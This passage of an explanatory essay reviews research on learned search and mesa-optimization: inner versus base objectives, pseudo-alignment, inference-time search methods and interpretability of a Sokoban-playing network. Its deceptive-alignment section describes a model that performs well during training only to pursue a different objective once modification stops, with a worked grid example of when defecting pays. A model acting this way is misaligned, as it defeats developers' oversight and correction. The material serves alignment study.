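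*Clarifying mesa-optimization* estimates that if each layer could carry out one step of tree search, a network with $n$ layers would get $n$ steps, and would probably do better with heuristics. Each layer also has its own weights, so training would have to build the same procedure separately in each one. The essay compares such a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a proper search but relies on instincts shaped by years of searching.

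It takes a position between the two camps, concluding that networks probably mix heuristics with fragments of search, and do so more as they become more capable, with no sudden switch to optimisation. It also makes testable predictions. For example, a network trained on the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit) should not rediscover the textbook algorithm. A commenter expected that it would, at least when the network has more layers than the weight limit has units. Testing such predictions seems more productive than arguing further about whether transformers "truly" search.

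The main reply to the argument that search takes too much computation is that the argument assumes a crude kind of search. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes a process that accepts a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. For example, a route-finder planning a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle can break the problem into smaller ones by first using the same method to find a route to Sacramento, so it need not list and score every route. Heuristics then help with the search instead of replacing it. Many of them work for a wide range of goals, so training would tend to favour networks that learn them once and reuse them.

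Some of this dispute is about what "search" means, as the exchange under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* shows. The side defending the title's claim counts a process as search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates, so human problem-solvers, who might evaluate a few dozen, hardly qualify. The other side regards human problem-solving as a central case of search. The argument that search takes too much computation is strong against a network that scores thousands of candidates in a single pass, but much weaker against one that divides a problem into parts and weighs up a few good options. Even this limited search would be enough for the network's inner objective to matter.

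### Learned controllers

The cost argument also does not apply to controllers, which steer towards a target without comparing candidates, as a thermostat does. The essay accepts that gradient descent might select for such networks. Demski regards learned search as the most worrying case, because a network that searches could model the world, including its own training, and plan around it, but he argues that controllers can matter too.

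His example is a network trained by reinforcement learning on a family of related tasks. It can keep improving at a new task after its weights are frozen, because its activations (the temporary numbers inside a running network) store what it has learned so far. Training might build this second learner inside the first because weight updates may be too slow, or rewards too rare, to keep up with a changing task. An update also comes only after the network has acted, so any earlier adaptation has to happen inside the network. If the network has learned a general way of learning, it could adapt to new situations and behave in novel ways without searching over plans.

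Critics answered that the evidence is less impressive than it sounds. In one common test, the network faces several slot machines, tries each, and settles on the one that pays best. A fixed rule such as "mostly choose whatever paid best recently" does the same. Adjusting to results in this way may be no more remarkable than responding to the ball's movement in Pong. Demski largely accepts this and sees a spectrum between applying learned patterns and using a general method of adapting. A forecaster that has learned to expect rain after rain will do better after each wet day in a wet spell, though it has learned nothing new about weather. As the patterns become more varied, learning a general method may at some point become easier than learning every pattern. We don't know where trained networks lie on this spectrum.

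### How the inner objective can differ from the base objective

If training does produce a network that searches, its developers face the problem of making its inner objective match the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the developers want.

Their simplest example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In these mazes, an agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things make the same moves and earn full reward. Suppose the trained agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. It may be unable to cope with the new maze at all. It may go to the blue door, in which case it is robustly aligned, meaning that its objective agrees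 with the base objective in new situations too. Or it may navigate skilfully to the red objects, in which case it is pseudo-aligned, meaning that the two objectives agreed in training but not beyond it. Pseudo-alignment is the worrying outcome because the agent keeps its skill in the new maze but uses it to pursue the wrong objective.

An agent with a fixed reflex of steering towards red would fail the same test, so the failure alone doesn't prove that an agent searches. Putting the red object behind a locked gate would show the difference, because the reflex would steer the agent into the gate, while a capable search might find the key.

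In an interview with Filan (2021), Hubinger said that training on the situations a system will meet isn't a sufficient remedy, because conditions always change somehow, even if only the date. Developers can continue training during deployment, but the network still has to generalise to each new input. They can correct a mistake only after the network has acted, which is fine if people can undo the mistake.

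Sometimes the training data contains enough information to tell two objectives apart, but selection can't use it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, with a reward whenever the lamp is on. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not from the button. But an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press as often as they can. Because training scores what they do, it favours neither.

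There are several reasons to expect the inner objective to be a proxy, an objective that correlated with the base objective in training. More objectives fit the training data than fit every situation, and some of them will be simpler than the intended one. Proxies also save computation. A child who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly lower their chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing a toe without that calculation. A penalty on running time could therefore make search less likely but make any search that does arise more likely to aim at a proxy. Gradient descent may also find a proxy first, because a network needs fewer working parts to pursue the proxy than to pursue it and track how it relates to the base objective.

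A robot trained to clean may do so while pursuing a different aim. If it aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, it cleans well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and start again. If it aims to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust, it may move on to the soil in a potted plant. A robot could also aim to minimise the amount of matter in existence and wrongly believe that cleaning destroys dirt. It behaves well because of this mistake, so it would behave worse if it understood the world better.

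Developers can respond by training on situations chosen to separate the base objective from its rivals, such as mazes with blue doors. If simpler objectives are easier for training to reach, the number of rivals grows exponentially with the length of the base objective. A 20-bit objective has about a million shorter ones. Developers don't need a separate situation for each rival, though, because one situation can eliminate many. A single blue door counts against every objective that depends on red doors. Knowing which differences to test is harder. For example, the people who built the first mazes evidently didn't think to vary the colour of the doors.

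### The evolution analogy

The best-known example comes from biology. Evolution selects organisms, roughly, for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning how well they and their relatives pass on shared genes. Plants mostly carry out responses that evolution has tuned in advance. Humans also plan, but for food, company, sex and much else rather than for copies of their genes. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* gives the example of the sex drive, which evolution favoured because it led to children. Contraception lets people have sex without conceiving, and many do. In this analogy, evolution is the base optimiser and the human brain is the learned optimiser with a different objective.

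At most, this shows that a selection process can produce an optimiser whose objective differs from the selection criterion, not how often gradient descent does so. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, and they point out an important difference. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, and this bottleneck favours compact designs such as a general ability to search, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* discounts the human example for the same reason, though a commenter doubted that the bottleneck matters so much, because search seems useful however it arises.

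Evolution and training also differ in what the learned optimiser can know. Early humans could not have discovered DNA from anything they saw or heard, so they would have needed an inborn concept of genes to care about them. They needed no such concept to care about pain and food, which they could sense directly. A language model may read descriptions of how developers train language models, so it could represent the base objective much more easily than early humans could represent their genes. This might make an inner objective that matches the base objective more likely than the analogy suggests, but it would also meet one of the conditions for deceptive alignment.

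It's also debatable whether humans fit the 2019 definition. People are often unsure what they want and change their minds about it, which doesn't look much like a search with one explicitly represented objective. A trained network might likewise have broad abilities but no single objective, in which case the question "what is its inner objective?" would have no clear answer.

### Deceptive alignment

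A network could learn what the base objective is without adopting it. Hubinger and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for a learned optimiser that does well on the base objective only because this protects its chances of achieving a different inner objective later. They propose that three conditions are necessary:

- Its inner objective extends across weight updates, so that what happens after an update counts for it now.
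- It can model the fact that training selects it for a particular base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end eventually, because training stops or because of something it does itself.

Without the first, the network has no reason to protect its objective from updates. Without the second, it can't tell that its current behaviour affects what it will be able to do later. And if the threat of modification never ends, it gains nothing by behaving well in the meantime.

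Their example is an agent on a 3 × 3 grid that plays five rounds. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's inner objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Developers can modify the agent only after round one and after round two. If it goes to B in either round, they replace its objective with the base objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it reaches B three times. An agent that knows these rules therefore reaches B most often by going to A until training ends.

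The result changes a lot if the agent can't tell which round it is in. Suppose that it goes to B with probability $p$ each time, until someone modifies it. The expected number of visits to B is

$$p + (1-p)\,p + 3p\,(1-p)^2 = 5p - 7p^2 + 3p^3$$

which is highest at $p = 5/9$, or about 0.56, and comes to about 1.13. (Hubinger and colleagues give a probability of 0.61, which does almost equally well.) Going to B every time gives 1. So nearly all of the benefit of deception in this example comes from being able to recognise the end of training. Hiding it completely would be difficult, because a system in use meets new problems, runs for longer and may have access to more memories than it did in training.

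The example also makes deception easy, since the agent knows all the rules and a single mistake replaces its whole objective. Gradient descent makes only a small change after any one mistake. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if updates reshape the inner objective quickly enough, the network ends up aligned. If the network first learns to behave perfectly as a means to its own objective, updates have little left to correct, and that objective may stay roughly as it is. They think the second outcome may be more likely because there are more pseudo-aligned objectives than robustly aligned ones. However, watching for chances to defect takes computation that an aligned network could use for the task, though on a hard task the extra computation might be small.

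The first condition, that the objective extends beyond a single episode, has the least support. A reward calculated separately for each episode gives training no direct reason to produce such an objective. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear what would encourage one, and their most plausible suggestion is a task that requires planning across episodes. The other conditions have more support, since a language model that has read about machine learning could plausibly model its own training, and most training does end.

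## Search added when the model is used

Developers can write a search themselves and run the trained network inside it, instead of relying on training to produce one. Such a search can return only what the network proposes, and it can pick out a good candidate only if the scorer ranks it above worse ones. Both limits apply to every method below, but which one matters more depends on the task.

### Best-of-n sampling

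Best-of-$n$ returns the highest-scoring of $n$ answers to the same prompt. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The weights stay the same, and no answer affects any other.

If the scorer is a perfect checker, the search succeeds whenever at least one answer is correct. When each answer is correct with probability $p$, all $n$ are wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

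$$\text{chance of success} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 32 attempts about 81% of the time. If it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, 32 attempts give it a 3% chance, and it would need about 1,640 to reach 81%. If it never produces a correct answer, more attempts don't help.

The formula holds for one problem at a time. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that applying it to the average success rate over a benchmark gives too high a figure. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a benchmark and can't solve any in the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, from which the formula predicts that 32 attempts per problem will solve about 81% of the benchmark, but they will solve only about 48%.

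Formal proofs have nearly perfect checkers, but most scorers make mistakes. Suppose 5% of a model's programs are correct and pass the tests, and 5% of the wrong ones pass too. Just over half of the programs that pass are correct. With 32 attempts, the search returns a correct program about 49% of the time, and with unlimited attempts about 51%, a limit that only better tests could raise for this model.

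Selection also changes which answers users see. KL divergence measures how far it moves the distribution of answers away from the model's own. It is the average, over the answers that the search returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the search made them. For best-of-$n$ it is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula above comes from ranking the model's possible answers by score. Let $u$ be the share of them that score below a given answer. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but for the best of $n$ samples it has density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging $\ln(n u^{n-1})$ over these best answers gives the formula.

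For $n$ = 16, it is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits). This is less than the 4 bits of optimisation that choosing the best of 16 represents, because only an answer at the very top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely, a 4-bit gain, and most winners rank a little lower and gain less. No answer can become more than 16 times as likely, whatever the scorer prefers. If the model gives a certain answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million.

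Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often used as the exact KL divergence, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the scorer prefers one of them. Best-of-$n$ soon returns that answer almost every time, so the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with $n$. The formula is accurate when every answer is very unlikely, as is usual for long texts. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error for $n$ = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats.

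Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $n$ answers outscores a fresh sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 94% for $n$ = 16. They think that values of $n$ below 1,000 give a very good trade-off between raising the score and staying close to the original model. A program can also apply the method to blocks of tokens instead of whole answers, which generally achieves a similar trade-off with $n$ about ten times smaller. This helps because the program can drop a bad beginning without generating the rest of the answer.

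### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree search builds candidates one step at a time and uses most of its computation on those that look good so far. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the version in AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, known as the prior, and a value, which estimates who will win.

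The current position is the root of the tree, and each branch is a move. For every move the program stores its prior $P$, the number of times the search has visited it, $N$, and the average value of the positions examined below it, $Q$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each round of the search into four phases:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the highest-ranked move at each position until it reaches one that isn't in the tree yet.
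2. Expansion: it adds this position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move.
3. Evaluation: it runs the network once on the new position to get a value and the priors for the next moves. If the game has ended there, it uses the actual result instead.
4. Backup: it carries the value back along the path to the root, adding 1 to each $N$ and updating each $Q$. The value changes sign at every turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

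During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these rounds for each move, in about 0.4 seconds. In a serious game the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because a high average from only two visits may just be luck.

The ranking in the selection phase comes from a formula called PUCT. At each position the program picks the move with the highest

$$Q + c\,P \times \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

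where $Q$, $P$ and $N$ are the move's own figures and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have gone well so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move collects visits. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

A low prior can delay the search from trying a good move for a long time. With $c$ = 1 and 100 visits to a position, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.06 has a bonus of 0.06 × 10 = 0.6. If its prior is 0.006, its bonus is only 0.06.

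The number of visits before a move is first tried depends on how the other moves score. Suppose the network's favourite move has a prior of 0.5, has received every visit so far, and keeps an average value of 0.1 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the program gives unvisited moves a $Q$ of 0, the move with a prior of 0.06 gets its first visit after about 15 visits to the favourite, and the move with a prior of 0.006 after about 430.

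The waits also depend on what the program assumes about moves it hasn't tried. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2020) counts them as losses, with a $Q$ of −1. In this example, that would raise the waits to about 350 and 34,000 visits. The paper's constant starts at 2.5 instead of 1, which shortens the waits. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, uses a separate setting for the value of untried moves, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains.

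In principle the wait always ends, because the square root grows without limit, but the search budget may run out first. PUCT is also partly a rule of thumb. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) contrasts it with an older rule, UCB1, whose bonus grows more slowly with total visits. Tree search with UCB1 provably converges on the best play as visits increase, but PUCT departs from that rule.

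A search may still miss a good move after visiting it once if the move looks bad at first. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested Leela on Plaskett's puzzle, an endgame in which White can force checkmate in 15 moves. Leela's network gave the winning first move a prior of 7.4% and another move 15.8%. After examining 60 million positions, Leela still hadn't found the checkmate, and 92.5% of those positions came after the other move.

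The low prior is only part of the explanation. The winning move received 7.4% of the search, which would be about 4.4 million positions. When Maharaj and colleagues supplied the first move, Leela found the checkmate after 5.5 million, not many more. But the winning line includes a knight sacrifice when White is already behind, and its benefit appears only once the whole checkmate is in the tree. Until then, the value estimates direct the search to other lines. Stockfish, a conventional chess program, did find the solution, but it had to examine about 500 million positions, starting from the position after the first move.

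The gains from tree search can nevertheless be very large. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with its bare network, which played the move with the highest prior. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the bare network scored 3,055. The same weights scored 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. This gain of 2,130 points depends partly on the network, because search would achieve far less with a worse one. The network had also learned from the results of earlier searches, which the next section covers.

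A good network lets a program search fewer positions. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) tested AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, against the 2016 version of Stockfish. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. It also improved more than Stockfish when given more time to think. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the number of positions isn't a fair measure of how much computation each used.

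Tree search in chess can score a finished game exactly, but it uses a learned scorer for every earlier position. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search therefore improves on the network's own choices as long as the network's value estimates are accurate enough. Scoring is harder for language models. No rules determine how good a half-finished essay or program is, so a tree search over text usually needs a learned scorer for partial answers.

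### Methods that build on earlier attempts

Evolutionary search keeps complete candidates and tries to improve them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this with computer programs. A user supplies a starting program and a scoring function. A language model receives some earlier programs with their scores and proposes changes, and the system runs and scores the new programs. It stores the promising ones for later rounds, including some that differ from the current best so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

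A search can need far fewer attempts if it keeps partial progress. Suppose a better program needs three changes, and the model gets each one right in 1 of 20 attempts. Independent attempts would get all three right once in 8,000 tries on average. A search that keeps each correct change as it finds it needs about 60 tries. This works only if the score rises after each change. If the score rises only when the program is finished, the search again needs about 8,000 tries.

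Agents that write a program, run the tests, read the errors and revise have the same advantage and weakness. In *OPT-BENCH*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a loop, partly inspired by AlphaEvolve. A model drafts a solution, then improves it if it is valid or repairs it if it isn't. They compared the loop with the same model making independent attempts, with no memory of earlier ones. They used 20 machine-learning tasks from the competition site Kaggle and 10 combinatorial problems, such as finding a short route through many cities.

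With 20 steps, GPT-4o's loop beat its independent attempts on 18 of the 20 machine-learning tasks. The loop run by Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest of the 19 models, won on only 6, so the feedback may have made its results worse. Many of the results in between could be due to luck, which alone would give 13 or more wins about 13% of the time. But all ten models that Li and colleagues group as proprietary won on more tasks than they lost, which is harder to explain by luck.

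On the combinatorial problems, GPT-4o's loop won only 4 of 10. Li and colleagues attribute this to the feedback: a higher accuracy score suggests which kind of change is working, but an error message about an invalid route gives little idea of how to fix it. On the machine-learning tasks, even the best model closed only 65% of the gap between the starting solution and a gold-medal one. Li and colleagues conclude that the base model's ability limits what the loop can achieve, which is the proposal limit again. The models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

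Test-time training loosens that limit by updating the weights for each task. Suppose a puzzle comes with four solved examples and one unsolved case. The program hides one solution at a time, trains a copy of the model to predict it from the other three examples, and then gives the adapted copy the unsolved case. If answers can be scored automatically, the program can instead use reinforcement learning on a single problem, repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them and updating the weights. The aim is one excellent answer, so it doesn't matter if the copy gets worse at other tasks.

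This method belongs partly to training, because gradient descent selects the weights, and partly to deployment, because it does so again for each task and whoever runs the search pays for the computation. If the method raised a model's success rate per attempt on a hard problem from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would rise from 3% to 81%. However, the updates use computation that could have gone into more attempts. The method also needs a training signal, which reinforcement learning doesn't get when every attempt fails.

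### How much search can replace training

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses how a developer should split a fixed budget between training a stronger model and doing more computation when people use it. The clearest measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), for which Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has simple rules, and changing the board size makes it easier or harder. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each.

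Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and gave each an Elo rating by having every pair play 1,024 matches. The strongest snapshots also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, to fix the scale. Most experiments used a search tree of 64 nodes, but Jones varied the tree from 1 node to 512 to compare training with search.

On the 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed for the same Elo rating by a factor of about 15, until the tree had shrunk to one node. An agent that needed 150 units of search compute would need only about 10 after ten times as much training. Search could replace training only up to a point, because enlarging the tree for any one snapshot helped a lot at first and then less and less.

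How often people will use the system determines whether more training or more search takes less total compute. Suppose that training takes a million units of compute and each move takes 15. Ten times as much training would add 9 million units and save 14 on each move, so it would reduce the total only after about 640,000 moves. A system that will play fewer moves than that uses less compute if it searches more and trains less.

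Jones had expected search compute to be worth much less than training compute, and was surprised that the two could replace each other so easily. His explanation is that a search needs to solve only the case in front of it, whereas training has to improve the network over the whole range of cases. The same reasoning applies in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, where tuning bits have to cover every kind of instance but search bits don't. The explanation seems right, but Jones offered it after seeing the result and didn't test it. It also doesn't predict a factor of 15, and the factor could well be different for a game with more complicated rules.

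Another of Jones's results resembles best-of-$n$. An agent with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Similarly, if one player draws 200 random numbers and another draws 100, the first has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest. Perhaps each agent in effect has a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and the agent whose best strategy is better wins. Jones regards the similarity as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

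Language models have no comparable exchange rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Snell and colleagues in which smaller models outperformed larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks when compute at deployment was allocated well. It adds that such gains depend on the task and on how the system searches and checks. Some of that compute may go into longer reasoning within one answer, which the section on language models covers.

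*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the benefits of extra training data and extra candidate answers in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. A learner trains on examples and produces $k$ candidate answers, and a reward model selects among them. Extra candidates help more than extra training data if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. This agrees with the best-of-$n$ formula, in which repeated attempts help a lot when the model sometimes succeeds and very little when it almost never does.

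Roberts and colleagues ask how training should change when the model will be used with search. Training a model with $N$ parameters (weights) on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and drawing $k$ samples takes about $2Nk$ operations per token position. A smaller model can therefore train on more text and draw more samples with the same amount of computation. Under the paper's sampling budget, a 70-billion-parameter model can draw one sample and a 7-billion-parameter model can draw ten. For the same training budget, the smaller model can also train on ten times as many tokens, or 100 times as many per parameter.

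A common rule of thumb, based on DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to use the model. Roberts and colleagues fitted formulas to 106 trained models and eight tasks, and found that when repeated sampling is included, it is better to train much smaller models on far more text than under the rule. They then trained some of these models, which outperformed models built by the rule at the same sampling budgets. Smaller models trained on more text were still the better choice after supervised fine-tuning.

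The models they trained all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple, such as short arithmetic and science questions, so applying the result to the largest models requires a long extrapolation. Their measure also counts a problem as solved if any of the $k$ samples is correct, which in effect assumes a perfect checker. With a weaker checker, the small model would lose part of its advantage, because it depends on the checker to find its occasional correct answer among many more wrong ones.

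## What has been found in networks that play Sokoban and chess

Puzzles and board games are good places to test for learned search because researchers know the rules, can work out the best moves and have some idea of what a plan would look like. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. A network that uses a large collection of rules of thumb might also play well, so researchers have to look inside a network to tell whether it is planning.

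*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. A search generates several whole or partial plans, predicts how each would turn out and selects the one with the highest value. A network that builds a single plan and repairs it along the way would act on a plan without searching, so it would fall outside the 2019 definition of a learned optimiser.

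### Reading a plan out of a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is recurrent, so it keeps an internal state from one move to the next. This state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Before every move, the network runs through the three layers three times, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence. It is small, with about 1.3 million weights. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, without a model of the game's rules. It also has no external search program, so any search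 during play would have to happen inside the network.

Guez and colleagues suspected that the Sokoban network planned, because it solves more levels when given extra time. Researchers can give it "thinking steps" by showing it the same board several times without carrying out its moves. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. This is consistent with planning, but some other slow process could also explain it.

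To see what the network represents, Bush and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict something of interest from a network's activations. For each square, one set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both sets could also predict "never". The smallest probes received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, so with five possible outputs they had 160 weights, far too few to solve a level from scratch.

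Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the activations. Giving a probe the surrounding 3 × 3 patch of activations helped very little, which suggests that the network stores its predictions about a square in the activations at that square.

Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows that usually trace connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these maps change as the network ran. In one level, a longer route replaced a short one that was blocked. In others, paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, for several boxes at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which explores from both the start and the goal until the two paths meet. These examples are the paper's main evidence that the network evaluates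 its plans, but they are weaker evidence than the probe results because they only describe individual levels.

### Does the network use the plan?

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Researchers therefore change the activations so that the probe reads a different plan, then check whether the agent follows it. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent this way. They also found that the plans appeared during training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking steps.

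Taufeeque and colleagues measured the effect in 2024, using levels that an agent can't solve by taking the obvious push each time. The prediction score in the table is F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. The causal effect is the share of interventions after which the agent did what the edited activations implied.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
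|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The researchers reported best-case figures because the agent often ignored edits that would have trapped a box against a wall. They tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, which is a more generous test than the average. Even so, the box-push plan stands out. The probe for the next box predicts reasonably well, but editing the information it uses hardly changes the agent's behaviour. Someone with only the prediction scores would have overestimated how much that information matters.

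The box-push probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The plan it decoded became longer and more accurate during thinking steps. This helped most in levels where an early push can block the rest of the solution. Without thinking steps, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon in these levels, but with six thinking steps it avoided the mistake.

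The agent also sometimes walks in circles before it does anything irreversible, and its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained a version that was penalised less for standing still than for moving. It spent about as many steps delaying as the original, but stood still for more of them. So the circles are probably not a mistake left over from training. Each one slightly reduces the agent's reward but gives the network more passes through its layers, and the better plan makes up for the lost reward. This gets around the limited number of steps in a forward pass, which was one of the main arguments against learned search.

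### Does it compare plans?

The 2024 study found good evidence for a plan but very little for a search. In one level the network first planned to push a box down and to the right, then changed to another route, so it had at least formed two plans one after the other. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of several plans at the same time or of a mechanism for choosing between them. They tried to train a probe to read off the value of a plan, but failed. They also found no relation between how much thinking steps helped on a level and how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine there. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best, but accepted that it might be searching by a different heuristic.

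A later paper with some of the same researchers reached a different conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network from the 2024 work again, this time reading its weights directly. The network has 96 channels (32 in each of three layers), and each channel holds one number for every square on the board. They inspected all 96 by hand and identified 59 as path channels. A high number in a "right" path channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it to the right. Some path channels cover the next few moves and others cover later moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second crossing until the first is over.

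They tested these labels by ablation, which means removing part of a network to see what stops working. They erased what the chosen channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To make the comparison fairer, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of attempts, slightly more than the best case for the earlier probe. They think the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

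The weights between these channels show how the plan forms:

1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent place short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other weights extend each piece by a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Going straight on has larger weights than turning, so a path turns mainly when something blocks it.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend paths also carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative route grow.
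4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two steps in constructed levels. In one level, the backward path from the target ran into a dead end, and negative numbers at the wall erased it. When the researchers forced those numbers positive, the path stayed and the network planned to push the box through the wall. In another level, a box had two equally good routes to its target. Both appeared in the path channels, and within a couple of steps the slightly stronger one removed the other. After the researchers deleted the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed.

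Both papers examined the same trained network, so a difference in learned algorithms can't explain their different conclusions. The 2024 study looked for a value attached to a whole plan. The 2025 paper describes a competition between directions at single squares, with information about targets and obstacles spreading along the paths, and a probe for a plan's overall value could easily miss that. The studies agree that the network has a plan, acts on it and improves it with more time. The 2025 paper has better evidence on whether the network compares alternatives, because deleting particular weights removed the choice between routes. But it tested only alternative routes for one box, and it's less clear whether the network ever compares different solutions to a whole level.

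The 2025 paper presents the network as a learned optimiser that acts in an environment and whose inner objective differs slightly from the base objective. In training, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a long route is worth less than a short one. The numbers in the path channels are not reduced for longer routes. The network usually takes the shorter route because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

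The strength of this evidence depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented objective". The path channels contain the plan, and their strength also helps determine which plan is chosen. There is no separate place where the network stores a goal and scores options against it. Taufeeque and colleagues say the channels resemble a value function, and note that some of the competing directions have a built-in advantage. Still, the network generates alternatives, removes those that fail and picks among the rest, which seems close enough to search to count against the claim that gradient descent wouldn't produce it. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the path-extending weights and the competition between directions in four other networks they trained from different random starts.

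### The AlphaZero training loop

Unlike the Sokoban network, Leela Chess Zero has a tree search around it when it plays, as well as optimisation in training and, apparently, some look-ahead inside the network. Its training follows a loop that DeepMind developed for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search guided by the network.
2. For every position, the program records how the search divided its visits among the possible moves, and later who won the game.
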